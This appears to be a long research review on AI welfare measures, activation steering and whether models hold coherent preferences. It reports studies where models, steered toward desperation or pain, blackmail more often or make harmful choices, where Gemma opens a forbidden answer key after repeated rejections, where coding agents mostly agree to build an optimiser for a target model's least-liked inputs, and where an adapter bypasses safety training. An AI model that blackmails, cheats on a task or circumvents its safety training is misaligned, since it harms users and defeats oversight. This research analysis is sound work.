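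The fitted utilities can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a utility scale only summarises choices. It can be fitted to any sufficiently consistent set of choices, whatever process produced them.

Ren and colleagues also studied behaviour outside the questionnaire. They gave models a tool for ending the conversation, and models used it more often in conversations with low utilities. *Do bots feel bad?* considers this closer to a test of valence than anything in the other studies it examines, but the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Models may also have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which could make them both end a conversation and call it sad. Steering the model along the probe's direction while keeping the conversation the same would help rule this out, but Ren and colleagues did not try it.

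The paper also asks whether models act to change their own states, as a person might take a painkiller without treating the injury. Ending a conversation could be an attempt to escape either the situation or the state it causes. The model's choices among the four doors don't settle this, because it was choosing between pictures. The paper therefore compares euphorics to superstimuli (exaggerated versions of things that normally attract an animal) rather than to drugs.

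A proposed painkiller test would offer a model three unexplained buttons that respectively add a valence direction to its activations, subtract it and do nothing. Berg and Kaiser came close to this test when they let OLMo-2-32B control its own steering. The model tended to clear strong negative steering, which is some evidence that it is averse to negative states. However, this result comes from only one model, and the steering direction was built from emotional passages rather than from Ren and colleagues' utilities.

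This dispute matters more for ethics than for control. A preference could be an effective control handle even without any pleasure, but whether building a dysphoric might wrong the model depends much more on what underlies the preference.

### The safety case for measuring these states

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, argue that developers should track such states whatever their moral status. They use "functional welfare" more broadly than the maze study did, for welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with a model's estimate of how well it is doing. For example, a model that keeps failing might give up or cheat.

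Their main argument is that goals alone don't explain when models misbehave. They cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who raised a model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72% by steering it towards desperation, without giving it a new goal or new information about its situation. They also cite Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found that steering along a pain direction raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%.

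If these states affect behaviour, a test that starts with a fresh conversation covers only one of them. Jhaveri and colleagues want evaluations to include a history of successes and failures, monitors to detect risky states, and training to keep the states within a safe range. They expect high states to bring flattery and excessive compliance, so they don't want models to be as happy as possible. By that reasoning, euphorics would be a poor safety measure even if they didn't reduce capability.

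Critics object that developers can train a model and its welfare indicators together, and that no outside failure would reveal a bad measure. Jhaveri and colleagues answer that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it explains behaviour, so researchers can test it. Several indicators should move together, and the state should predict behaviour in new settings. If training changes the state, the trained and original models should also continue the same conversation differently.

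They applied these tests to Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised its frustration, as judged by another model, by 4.25 points on a ten-point scale. In separate scenarios where it had a chance to misbehave, Gemma did so 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% of the time after seven neutral replies. Most of the increase came from Gemma opening a forbidden answer key.

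Frustration could explain this, but so could running out of legitimate ideas after seven rejections, which is the reason Gemma gave for opening the key. Probes for frustration and desperation predicted misbehaviour even after the researchers adjusted for the number of rejections, which supports the frustration explanation. But steering Gemma towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about the same as steering in a random direction. The steering was mild, so this is only weak evidence that desperation doesn't cause misbehaviour.

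The training results are also mixed. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, narrated in a neutral tone, and on examples of finding and fixing mistakes. On identical conversation histories, the trained model misbehaved 16.3 percentage points less often than the original. It improved about as much after neutral histories, so the training seems to have made it better behaved in general. Two other kinds of training reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection but made the model worse at correcting errors.

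The case for measuring these states is therefore stronger than the case for any particular way of changing them. Most of the large effects come from steering, and Jhaveri and colleagues describe naturally occurring states as weaker.

### Asking models to build the reversed optimiser

Ren and colleagues addressed their call for restraint to researchers, but AI models now write much of the code for experiments on other models. Cassel and colleagues tested whether models would build a dysphoric optimiser on request. This was one of several tasks in their study of welfare regard, which they define as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake.

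Cassel and colleagues gave each model, working as a coding agent, a casual request to write software that would find the inputs another model liked least, based on that model's own choices. In one version, the working folder contained Ren and colleagues' paper. In another, it contained their code, which the agent had to invert, and in a third, the prompt described the method. A fourth version named the target, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked for text inputs only. Cassel and colleagues never suggested in the requests that the experiment might be bad for the target. They told the agents to write the code but not run it, and collected 25 attempts for each condition.

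Most attempts complied. The table shows how often each model refused or removed the harmful core of the request and explained the change.

| Model | Did not build the core |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% |

Averaged equally over the five models, about 93% of attempts included the core of the optimiser.

Claude protected the target mostly by refusing. In one case, where the target was another Claude model, it objected to building "a distress-maximizer for my own model family". GPT-5.5 more often built the optimiser with a filter that rejected abusive or harmful strings. The filter could block some of the worst inputs, but GPT-5.5 usually said it was meant to keep the search on topic, not to protect the target. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 also wrote the scripts to run only if the user acknowledged that the goal was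 to minimise the target's wellbeing, which would not stop anyone who wanted to run them.

No model asked the target for its consent in any of the study's tasks. None proposed compensating one copy of a model for harm done to another, even when the folder contained the paper that recommends this.

Claude may refuse out of concern for the target, or only because it is averse to anything that looks harmful. Its behaviour fits concern somewhat better. Across four tasks, including this one, it took more protective action when the target was a larger model (rank correlation 0.81). In one of the other tasks, it dismissed the ethics of lying to a very small model. But its stated reasons may not be its real ones, and Cassel and colleagues claim to measure only apparent regard.

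The scoring of this task also deserves some caution. Cassel and colleagues normally used Claude Fable 5.1 to judge refusals and expressions of concern, but its safety filter blocked it from assessing about a third of the dysphoric attempts. For those, they used Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts. Opus 4.8 was one of the five models under test, although it wasn't told which model had written the code.

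## Does reversing the sign produce the opposite?

Reversing the search for a euphoric means running a new search, so its result may not be the opposite of the first. A steering vector v does have an exact numerical opposite, −v, but the model's later layers determine how −v changes the text, and that change may not be the opposite of the one v produces.

### What the minus sign assumes

The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a version by Chris Olah of Anthropic. In this version, concepts combine by addition, so the vector for informal feedback is the sum of one for feedback and one for an informal style. A vector's length also corresponds to the concept's intensity, so a vague reference to Monday produces a shorter "Monday" vector than a clear one does.

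Sign reversal depends on a third claim, that a concept's opposite lies at negative lengths. This doesn't follow from the other two. A text that has nothing to do with Monday has a "Monday" length of zero, and it's unclear what a negative length would mean. "Good" is a more promising case because it has an opposite in ordinary language. But a model could represent good and bad as two separate directions that each start at zero. Subtracting "good" would then leave "bad" unchanged.

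Braun places activations on a scale along the steering direction, with the average positive example at +1, the average negative example at −1 and the midpoint at 0. Subtracting the whole vector moves an activation down by 2, so one that starts at the midpoint ends at −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the average negative example. Reading −2 as "worse than the usual bad answer" makes sense only if the behaviour follows a straight line, the line points the same way in every context, and distance along it tracks intensity.

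### One vector, four behaviours

Hewitt, lead author of the learned-word papers, tested both of Olah's claims on common language models. In the first experiment, a single vector steered a model to do a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steered a model to do a different task, but their sum steered it to do an unrelated third task.

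Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a list of numbers to improve a score. The score rose when a vector made example answers more probable and fell when it changed the model's output more than necessary.

A small calculation shows how a network could respond this way. Let x be the position along the vector, and let ReLU(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks use this function or a close relative. A later layer could compute:

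response = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

The response is 0 at x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onwards. Four such responses, centred on different values of x, could each switch on a different task. This response is also 0 at every negative x, so subtracting the vector would switch the task off without producing its opposite.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are unnatural. A search over thousands of numbers can find strange solutions, and these vectors, unlike mean-difference vectors, are required to do four things. Hewitt replies that trained vectors steer better than mean differences, that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also odd, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it.

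The reply is fair, but the experiments only prove that such vectors exist. They don't show how often a vector found in the usual way changes its effect with strength, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. But changing a vector's length alone can switch the task, so a vector that works at +c still has to be tested at −c.

There is also some evidence that ordinary steering vectors are not simply concept directions. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of many candidate features, to break down vectors for 950 concepts from four steering methods. The feature that matched the concept was among the 20 largest at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors steer without containing the concept's own direction, or the autoencoder's features are the wrong units. Hewitt has seen no reason to call those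 features more natural, which is consistent with the second possibility.

### Why the same vector helps one input and hurts another

Adding a vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Braun measured the share of questions on which adding a vector made the target answer less likely in Llama 2 7B Chat, typically building each vector from 250 pairs of answers and testing it on 500 new questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper from the same project, tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven produced vectors that had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

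Agreement among the training pairs predicts how reliable a vector is, and Braun measures it with the difference d between the positive and negative activations of each pair. The agreement is the average cosine between these differences and the steering vector v, where a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle:

agreement = mean of (d · v) / (|d| |v|)

Suppose one behaviour has the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and the agreement is 0.95. Another behaviour has the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a mean of (1, 0) and an agreement of 0.32. The second mean points in a very different direction from both of its differences, so subtracting it doesn't reverse either of them.

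The usual summary of steerability can hide what happens at negative strengths. Braun applies each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, measures the average gap between the model's scores for the two answers, and fits a straight line whose slope is the steerability score. The slope is 1 for a behaviour that changes by 1 per unit of strength in both directions, but also for one that falls by 2 per unit under subtraction and doesn't respond to addition. Assessing reversal therefore requires separate results for negative and positive strengths.

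An autoencoder feature may also steer a model less easily when its direction lies close to another feature's. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49, in the strongest case, between how easily a feature steers the model and how close its direction is to its nearest neighbour.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, start from a related observation. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some must overlap. Pushing on one concept then pushes on others. Their hypothesis divides the effect of a vector on a particular prompt into three parts:

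- The *axis* runs from the prompt's current activation to one that would express the concept fluently. Moving along it is the ideal intervention for that prompt.
- The *normal plane* is perpendicular to the axis. A vector averaged over other prompts usually misses the axis, and the plane contains the part of the miss that matters most.
- *Sensitive sectors* are the directions in that plane that help the concept appear. In other directions, competing concepts delay or suppress it.

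The experiments covered 100 concepts, mainly using Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When the part of the vector that lay off the axis was shrunk, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. This suggests that the off-axis part contributes some of the vector's effect on the concept and causes much of the loss of coherence.

Gao and colleagues also compared prompts that had similar axes. If the axis determined the sensitive sectors, these prompts should respond at similar strengths, but the correlation was −0.034. They conclude that researchers can't predict the favourable sector from the observed vectors. A correlation near zero fits this explanation, but it would also fit any other hidden cause, or noise in measuring when a concept first appears.

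The hypothesis is compatible with Braun's result, because agreement predicts which behaviours respond well overall, and the sectors are meant to explain why the effect on a single prompt remains unpredictable. It fits Hewitt's result less well, because Gao and colleagues still assume that each concept has a fixed direction and attribute the failures to overlap, whereas Hewitt's vectors show a model responding to one direction in several unrelated ways.

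The tests measured how soon a concept appears, not what subtraction does, but the geometry shows that subtracting even a perfect "good" vector can be nearly useless for reaching a bad answer. Suppose a prompt's activation is at (0, 0), a good answer is at (3, 1) and a bad one is at (−1, 2). Subtracting the ideal "good" vector moves the activation to (−3, −1), which is about 82 degrees away from the direction of the bad answer.

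### What else lies in the opposite direction

Subtracting a concept can make unrelated words more likely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which each concept adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the score of every word in the vocabulary. When the researchers subtracted the concept of academic and commercial publishing, publishing words became less likely, as intended. Words with negative amounts became more likely, including "problem" and "breakpoints", which are not the opposite of publishing in any useful sense.

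Suppose the concept adds 2 to the score of "journal" and −1 to the score of "breakpoints". Subtracting the concept three times lowers the score of "journal" by 6 and raises the score of "breakpoints" by 3, which multiplies the relative odds of "breakpoints" by about 20. The researchers avoided this by subtracting only the positive amounts, which removes the concept but doesn't try to find its opposite.

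Reversal can also change abilities unrelated to the target concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 2 2B slightly toward some concepts raised its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. With the sign reversed, some of the gains vanished or became losses. A drop in accuracy after subtracting "good" might therefore be a side effect of the direction, not a sign that the model now favours wrong answers.

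Such side effects are hard to predict from the vectors alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) took pairs of behaviours and measured how steering for each one changed the other. Among pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusals either.

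### A behaviour near its ceiling

Adding and subtracting a direction can have unequal effects even when the direction isn't faulty. Suppose a model gives a good answer 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1, and the vector is symmetrical, so that adding it multiplies the odds by 100 and subtracting it divides them by 100. Adding the vector then raises the share of good answers to about 99.9%, while subtracting it lowers the share to about 16%.

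| Good answers without steering | After adding v | After subtracting v |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 5% | 84% | 0.1% |

Adding the vector and subtracting it are equally strong pushes in the first row, but adding it gains 5 percentage points and subtracting it loses 79. Percentages alone could therefore make the vector seem to work only in reverse. Braun's measure avoids this problem because it uses the gap between the model's scores for two answers, which is the logarithm of their odds.

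*Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) describes an experimental model with a built-in control for sentiment. With the control at zero, the model gave "Good" a probability of 91.4% and "Bad" 3.3%. The control succeeded 98% of the time in the positive direction, which required a shift of only 6.6 percentage points, and 88% of the time in the negative direction, which required a shift of more than 85.

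A ceiling effect can explain why steering works in only one direction, but it doesn't explain every case. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026), a model described one group of ambiguous pictures as a duck 91.7% of the time. Steering towards "duck" changed nothing, while steering towards "rabbit" produced rabbit captions in 33.3% of cases and left the text fluent. In another group, the model gave one reading 30% of the time and the other 50%. Steering towards the first reading raised it to 60%, but steering towards the second left it at 50%, even though it had plenty of room to rise.

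The third group could show either a young or an old woman, and the model's captions never described her as either. Steering in either direction changed details in the captions, such as the hair, hat and lighting. At higher strengths the captions became less fluent, but they still didn't include either age. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but this case shows that a vector can change what the model writes without producing either of the two answers it was supposed to separate.

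### An axis without labelled ends

In the methods described so far, researchers knew which end of a direction was positive because they had labelled the examples. Methods that work without labels can find a direction without identifying which end is positive. An early example is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out what a model treats as true.

The method turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It then fits a probe that assigns each statement a probability of being true. Exactly one of the two statements should be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0:

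loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

If the probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01. If it gives "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9, the loss is also 0.01. A probe that labels every truth false therefore has the same loss as one that gets everything right. A few questions with known answers can show which of the two a probe is.

Lu and colleagues found their axis of agreement with principal component analysis, which also leaves the sign of the axis arbitrary. Someone has to look at the model's answers to decide which end means "support". A mistake at this step in building a handle for "good" would reverse the handle.

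### Training the minus side

If subtraction doesn't reliably give the opposite, researchers can include negative strengths in the training. Cao and colleagues did this in 2024 with bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, describe and compare with their own method. BiPO multiplies the gain in the DPO formula, the quantity in square brackets, by the steering strength c:

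loss = −log σ(c · β · gain)

When c is positive, training rewards the vector for making the answer with the concept more likely relative to the answer without it. When c is negative, training rewards the vector for making the answer without the concept relatively more likely.

The effect of training with a negative c depends on the second answer in each pair. Wu and colleagues paired answers that included a concept, such as terms related to apple trees, with ordinary answers to the same request. With these pairs, a negative c trains the model to give an ordinary answer, without the apple-tree terms. Training the model to produce an opposite would require pairs that include one, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question.

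Wu and colleagues also suspect that BiPO works poorly for drastic changes, because its loss compares the steered model with the original one and so favours answers that were already likely under the original. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops that comparison and gives extra weight to the answer with the concept when that answer is unlikely under the original model.

RePS also abandons the idea that minus should mirror plus. On the positive side it adds the vector w. On the negative side it removes whatever part of the activation already points along w, and does nothing if there is none:

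h(new) = h − (max(h · w, 0) / |w|²) · w

In the earlier example with two good and two bad answers, w would be (3, 1). The formula moves the new activation from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.6), at position 0, just as erasing did. But it does not move the bad answer at (−1, 0), because that answer's product with w is −3. The negative setting can bring an activation down to neutral but not past it.

On Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS steered better than BiPO and ordinary training on example answers, though prompting generally worked better still. At suppressing a concept, RePS matched ordinary training on the Gemma 2 models and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also resisted jailbreaks that defeated written instructions to avoid the concept. These results support removing a concept as a practical goal, but they don't show whether reversing the sign can produce the concept's opposite,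 which the negative side of RePS was not meant to do.

### Honest and dishonest from two words

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tries to make reversing the sign produce truly opposite behavior, using almost no labels. The only human input is the pair of words "honest" and "dishonest". A template inserts each word into the same prompt, giving "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" followed by, for example, a question about the capital of France. The model processes both prompts but writes no answer. The two final activations are about 95% the same, and the remaining difference should contain whatever would make one version answer "Paris" and the other "Berlin".

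Clark used 800 such pairs to train an adapter, a small add-on that rotates and rescales what selected layers contribute to the residual stream. The adapter can be set to +1, 0 or −1. Clark trained it to move the difference between the paired activations one way along the original honest-to-dishonest line at +1 and the opposite way at −1.

Opposite movements inside the model might still fail to change its answers in opposite ways, so Clark added a monotonicity constraint. It uses the gap between the log-probabilities of two continuations:

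gap = log p(first continuation) − log p(second continuation)

One setting must raise the gap above its unsteered value and the other must lower it. If the gap starts at 0.5, values of 1.5 at +1 and −0.3 at −1 satisfy this constraint. Values of 1.5 and 0.9 violate it because both are above 0.5. Another constraint keeps the text coherent by limiting how much the adapter can change the probability of each next token.

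The two words define the axis, but the constraint accepts either order, so training doesn't guarantee that +1 will be the honest end. Which end becomes honest depends on the model's behaviour during training and can change with the random seed. Clark therefore tests the finished adapter on a small validation set before naming the ends.

The test used 1,360 moral dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a collection in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty and self-interest. The table shows how often each method changed Gemma 3 1B's answers. The overall score subtracts wrong changes from correct ones and penalises changes to the answers to control questions, such as mathematics problems or what the model's favourite colour is.

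| Method | Honesty answers changed | Changed the wrong way | Control answers changed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | 31.2 |
| Prompting | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 4.5 |
| Arithmetic steering vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

AntiPaSTO changed about 30% of the honesty answers, three times as many as prompting did, and nearly all of the changes were in the intended direction. But it changed a larger share of the control answers, so its effect isn't specific to honesty.

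An example run on OLMo 3 7B supports the same conclusion. Between −1 and +1, the model's score for the honest answer rose by 0.8, from −0.2 to 0.6, and its score for correct mathematics rose by 1.0. A dishonest model might well give false answers in mathematics, so that change could be part of the trait. But the score also rose by 1.6 on questions that have no honest answer, such as those about a favourite colour.

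In the same run, prompting the model to be honest lowered its honesty score from 0.3 to −0.4, the same drop as prompting it to be dishonest. Clark argues that safety training makes models resist this kind of role-play and that the adapter bypasses that resistance.

The adapter was not equally reliable in both directions. Steering against trained behaviour often damaged the text sooner than steering with it. Across 500 runs, however, the harder direction depended mostly on the random seed, and only 8% of questions showed a consistent asymmetry. If the model's own habits were limiting the steering, they should have favoured the same direction every time, so much of the imbalance must come from how the adapter was trained. With extra tuning, the method scored 43.9 on Gemma 3 12B and 25.7 on Qwen3 14B, but no better than 9.4 on Llama 3.1 8B.

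### Opposition, absence or breakdown

To classify the effect of reversing the sign, researchers need to name the expected opposite and check whether it becomes more common than it was without steering. They also need to measure the loss of the original trait and check that the text is still fluent.

| Result at the negative setting | How to recognise it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | The named opposite becomes more common | Clark's honesty adapter on some dilemmas; Lu and colleagues' axis, which made a model argue against a claim |
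| Absence | The trait fades and ordinary answers replace it | Wu and colleagues' RePS; learned words trained with default answers as their opposites |
| Breakdown | Unrelated words appear or the text loses fluency | The publishing concept; the captions of the young or old woman |

Most of the evidence that reversing the sign produces the opposite comes from tests with two possible answers. Gilg and colleagues' vector could move Gemma's choice to either of two tasks, and Berg and Kaiser's could make a model favour or avoid a zone. In such tests, anything that makes one answer less likely makes the other more likely, so the results can't show whether reversing the vector adds support for the opposite answer or only removes support for the original.

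Open-ended writing can distinguish them, and reversing "good" has not produced a clear opposite in that setting. Gemma refused a request for a "not good" recipe, and it refused tasks at both ends of the preference vector. Researchers who reversed either handle in an ordinary assistant have not seen malicious help, the opposite that would matter most for safety. A method that trains both signs could aim for malicious help directly, but only if its examples or contrasting words already specified malice. The result would then reflect the researchers' idea of the opposite as much as the model's.

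## Do the handles capture coherent values?

Reversing a handle can reveal something about a model's values only if the model applies a consistent standard and the handle captures it. Otherwise the result depends on which question the researchers asked or which examples they used. Four tests help to check for a consistent standard:

- *Transitivity*: a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.
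- *Rewording*: its preferences should stay the same when researchers put the question differently.
- *Words and deeds*: what it says about itself should match what it does.
- *New contexts*: a handle made from one set of tasks should work on others.

A model can pass a test of transitivity and still fail a test of consistency across wordings. For example, if it always chose the option with the longer description, its choices would be perfectly transitive, but adding a few words to a description could reverse them.

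### Transitive choices

Mazeika and colleagues made the main case for coherence. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, then looked for cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random picks would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns for three picks are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. As models grew more capable, cycles became rarer and a single utility scale predicted the models' choices more accurately.

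In a later replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models in four domains, such as which country's people to save and which policies to adopt. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. Even the small Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities behave as decision theory requires. If receiving $100 has a utility of 3 and receiving nothing has a utility of 1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 2. Larger models came closer to this rule. For gambles whose odds the model had to estimate, such as an election, models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.68). When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest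 models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

These results show that something in the model ranks the options, but they don't show that the ranking comes from a system of values. Choosing by any single score would produce transitive choices, even if the score only measured how pleasant each option's description sounds. Cho and colleagues found that moral content distorted a model's ratings of grammar and price, so the ranking could plausibly come from an overall sense of "favourable". Confusing several kinds of good in this way would make a model's choices look more coherent.

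### Improving an option without making it win

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied this test to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a seven-rung ladder, and kept the 100 ladders whose order passed an audit by GPT-5.5. They compared every rung with 30 other outcomes in 20 trials per pair, with each option first in half of them. The share of trials a rung wins should never fall as the rungs improve.

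On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the win-rate curves passed. Yet when models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model's choices might therefore form a cycle, with rung 5 chosen over rung 4, rung 4 over some other outcome, and that outcome over rung 5.

The conflict with the earlier figure of under 1% is smaller than it looks. A curve fails if even one of its six steps goes the wrong way. If each step went the right way 92% of the time, independently of the others, only 61% of curves would pass. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled from very varied outcomes, while neighbouring rungs are nearly alike. Both results fit a model that ranks very different outcomes reliably but similar ones unreliably. However, models can tell the rungs apart in direct comparisons, which complicates this explanation. The value a model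 assigns to an option seems to depend partly on the alternative.

The test also passes a model that chooses the ladder's outcome every time, however weak the rung, because the resulting curve is flat and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat, and a statistical test found a rising trend in only 58% of them, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its passes may therefore reflect insensitivity to the strength of the rungs rather than coherence.

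Ajayi and colleagues dispute the claim that coherence rises with scale. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the full model in both columns, and reasoning helped at every size. But reasoning lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

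Pass rates also varied by topic. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. A handle for "good" might therefore capture a more consistent standard for life and species than for religion.

### Changing the answers on offer

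Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. But in every version, the model had to choose one of two options.

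In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries, first on a four-point scale with no neutral answer. The model favoured some countries over others, as it had in *Utility Engineering*. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in 100% of comparisons.

Forced choices don't necessarily invent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so if GPT-4o had been indifferent, its utilities for the countries should have been equal. Its training may also have taught it to say that all lives matter equally, in which case the neutral option would hide a preference that the forced choice reveals. But the preference could be very weak. Someone who doesn't mind whether they drink tea or coffee may still pick tea more often when they have to choose.

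The method of reporting the result can make a weak preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here a is how steeply utility rises with the number of people, and b is the country's starting level. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. From such curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

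Suppose a is 0.2 and the difference in b is 0.46. The exchange rate is then e^2.3, or about ten lives to one. But if each utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose the favoured country only about 63% of the time when both options involve the same number of people. These are not GPT-4o's actual values, but they show that a large exchange rate can come from a mild preference between countries and a model that barely responds to the number of lives.

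Khan and colleagues found other effects of format. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversed the order of the possible answers, and varied whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the countries' human answers. In another experiment, models compared cover letters expressing contrasting cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating produced some of the largest shifts.

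The survey answers and cover letters may involve only weak preferences, which are the easiest to disturb. Zhou and Ackerman's replication also used forced choices, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The safest way to build a handle is to offer the model a neutral answer and fit the handle to the preferences that remain.

### How 95% became 65%

The order of two options can also distort a handle itself. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that runs the same stack of layers four times for each token. A small evaluator network took the model's activations for two replies as input and predicted which reply a person had preferred. The labels came from people, so the experiment doesn't concern the model's own values, but researchers use a similar method to study those values.

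The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy, but it had always placed the preferred reply first when testing the evaluator. In a rerun, swapping the order lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%. For about three-quarters of the pairs, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first. The revised version reports 64.7% accuracy, still better than the 52.9% from always picking the longer reply.

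The correction scores each pair in both orders:

content score = ½ · [s(preferred, other) − s(other, preferred)]

A positive value of s means that the evaluator picks the first reply. Suppose s is 1.0 when the preferred reply comes first and 1.5 when the other reply does. The original test would count this pair as correct because 1.0 is positive. But the content score is −0.25, so the evaluator leans towards the wrong reply, and its bias towards the first reply hides the mistake.

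A second control keeps both examples from a pair together when dividing the data into training and test sets. For a linear probe, the first version had turned each pair of replies into two examples, the difference d between the replies and its negative, −d. It then split the examples at random, so one could land in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe's score for −d is always minus its score for d, so a probe that learned to classify one correctly would also classify the other correctly. The probe's reported accuracy was 84.5%. With this control and the third in place, Kirin obtained 61.5%.

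The third control raised the comparable accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6% by keeping the end of each text and giving half credit for ties. The two texts in each pair differed only in the final reply, but an earlier correction had cut off the end of long texts. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and the scoring counted all of them as errors.

Mazeika et al. and Ajayi et al. used each order equally often, and Gilg et al. tested their probe on separate tasks and on whole topics excluded from its training. Their results are therefore less prone to the first two errors.

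Kirin also points out that a preference vector can't reveal cycles in a model's preferences. A linear probe gives each reply one score and ranks a pair by subtracting, so its rankings are always transitive, even if the model's own choices contain many cycles. Only a more flexible network could detect preferences that arise only when two replies are compared. Kirin tested a network that read both replies together, and it reached 65.6%, compared with 64.9% for one that scored them separately. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so the test doesn't settle whether the model has such preferences.

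### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

A model's ranking might be coherent and still influence nothing except its next forced choice. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a mock competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three models then compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

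| First version compared with second | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort, no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, while the other three show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the panel could detect it. Offering a larger gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting models reason before writing an essay. The models could have written better entries for high-ranked outcomes, because those entries did no better than a baseline that the plea for effort easily beat.

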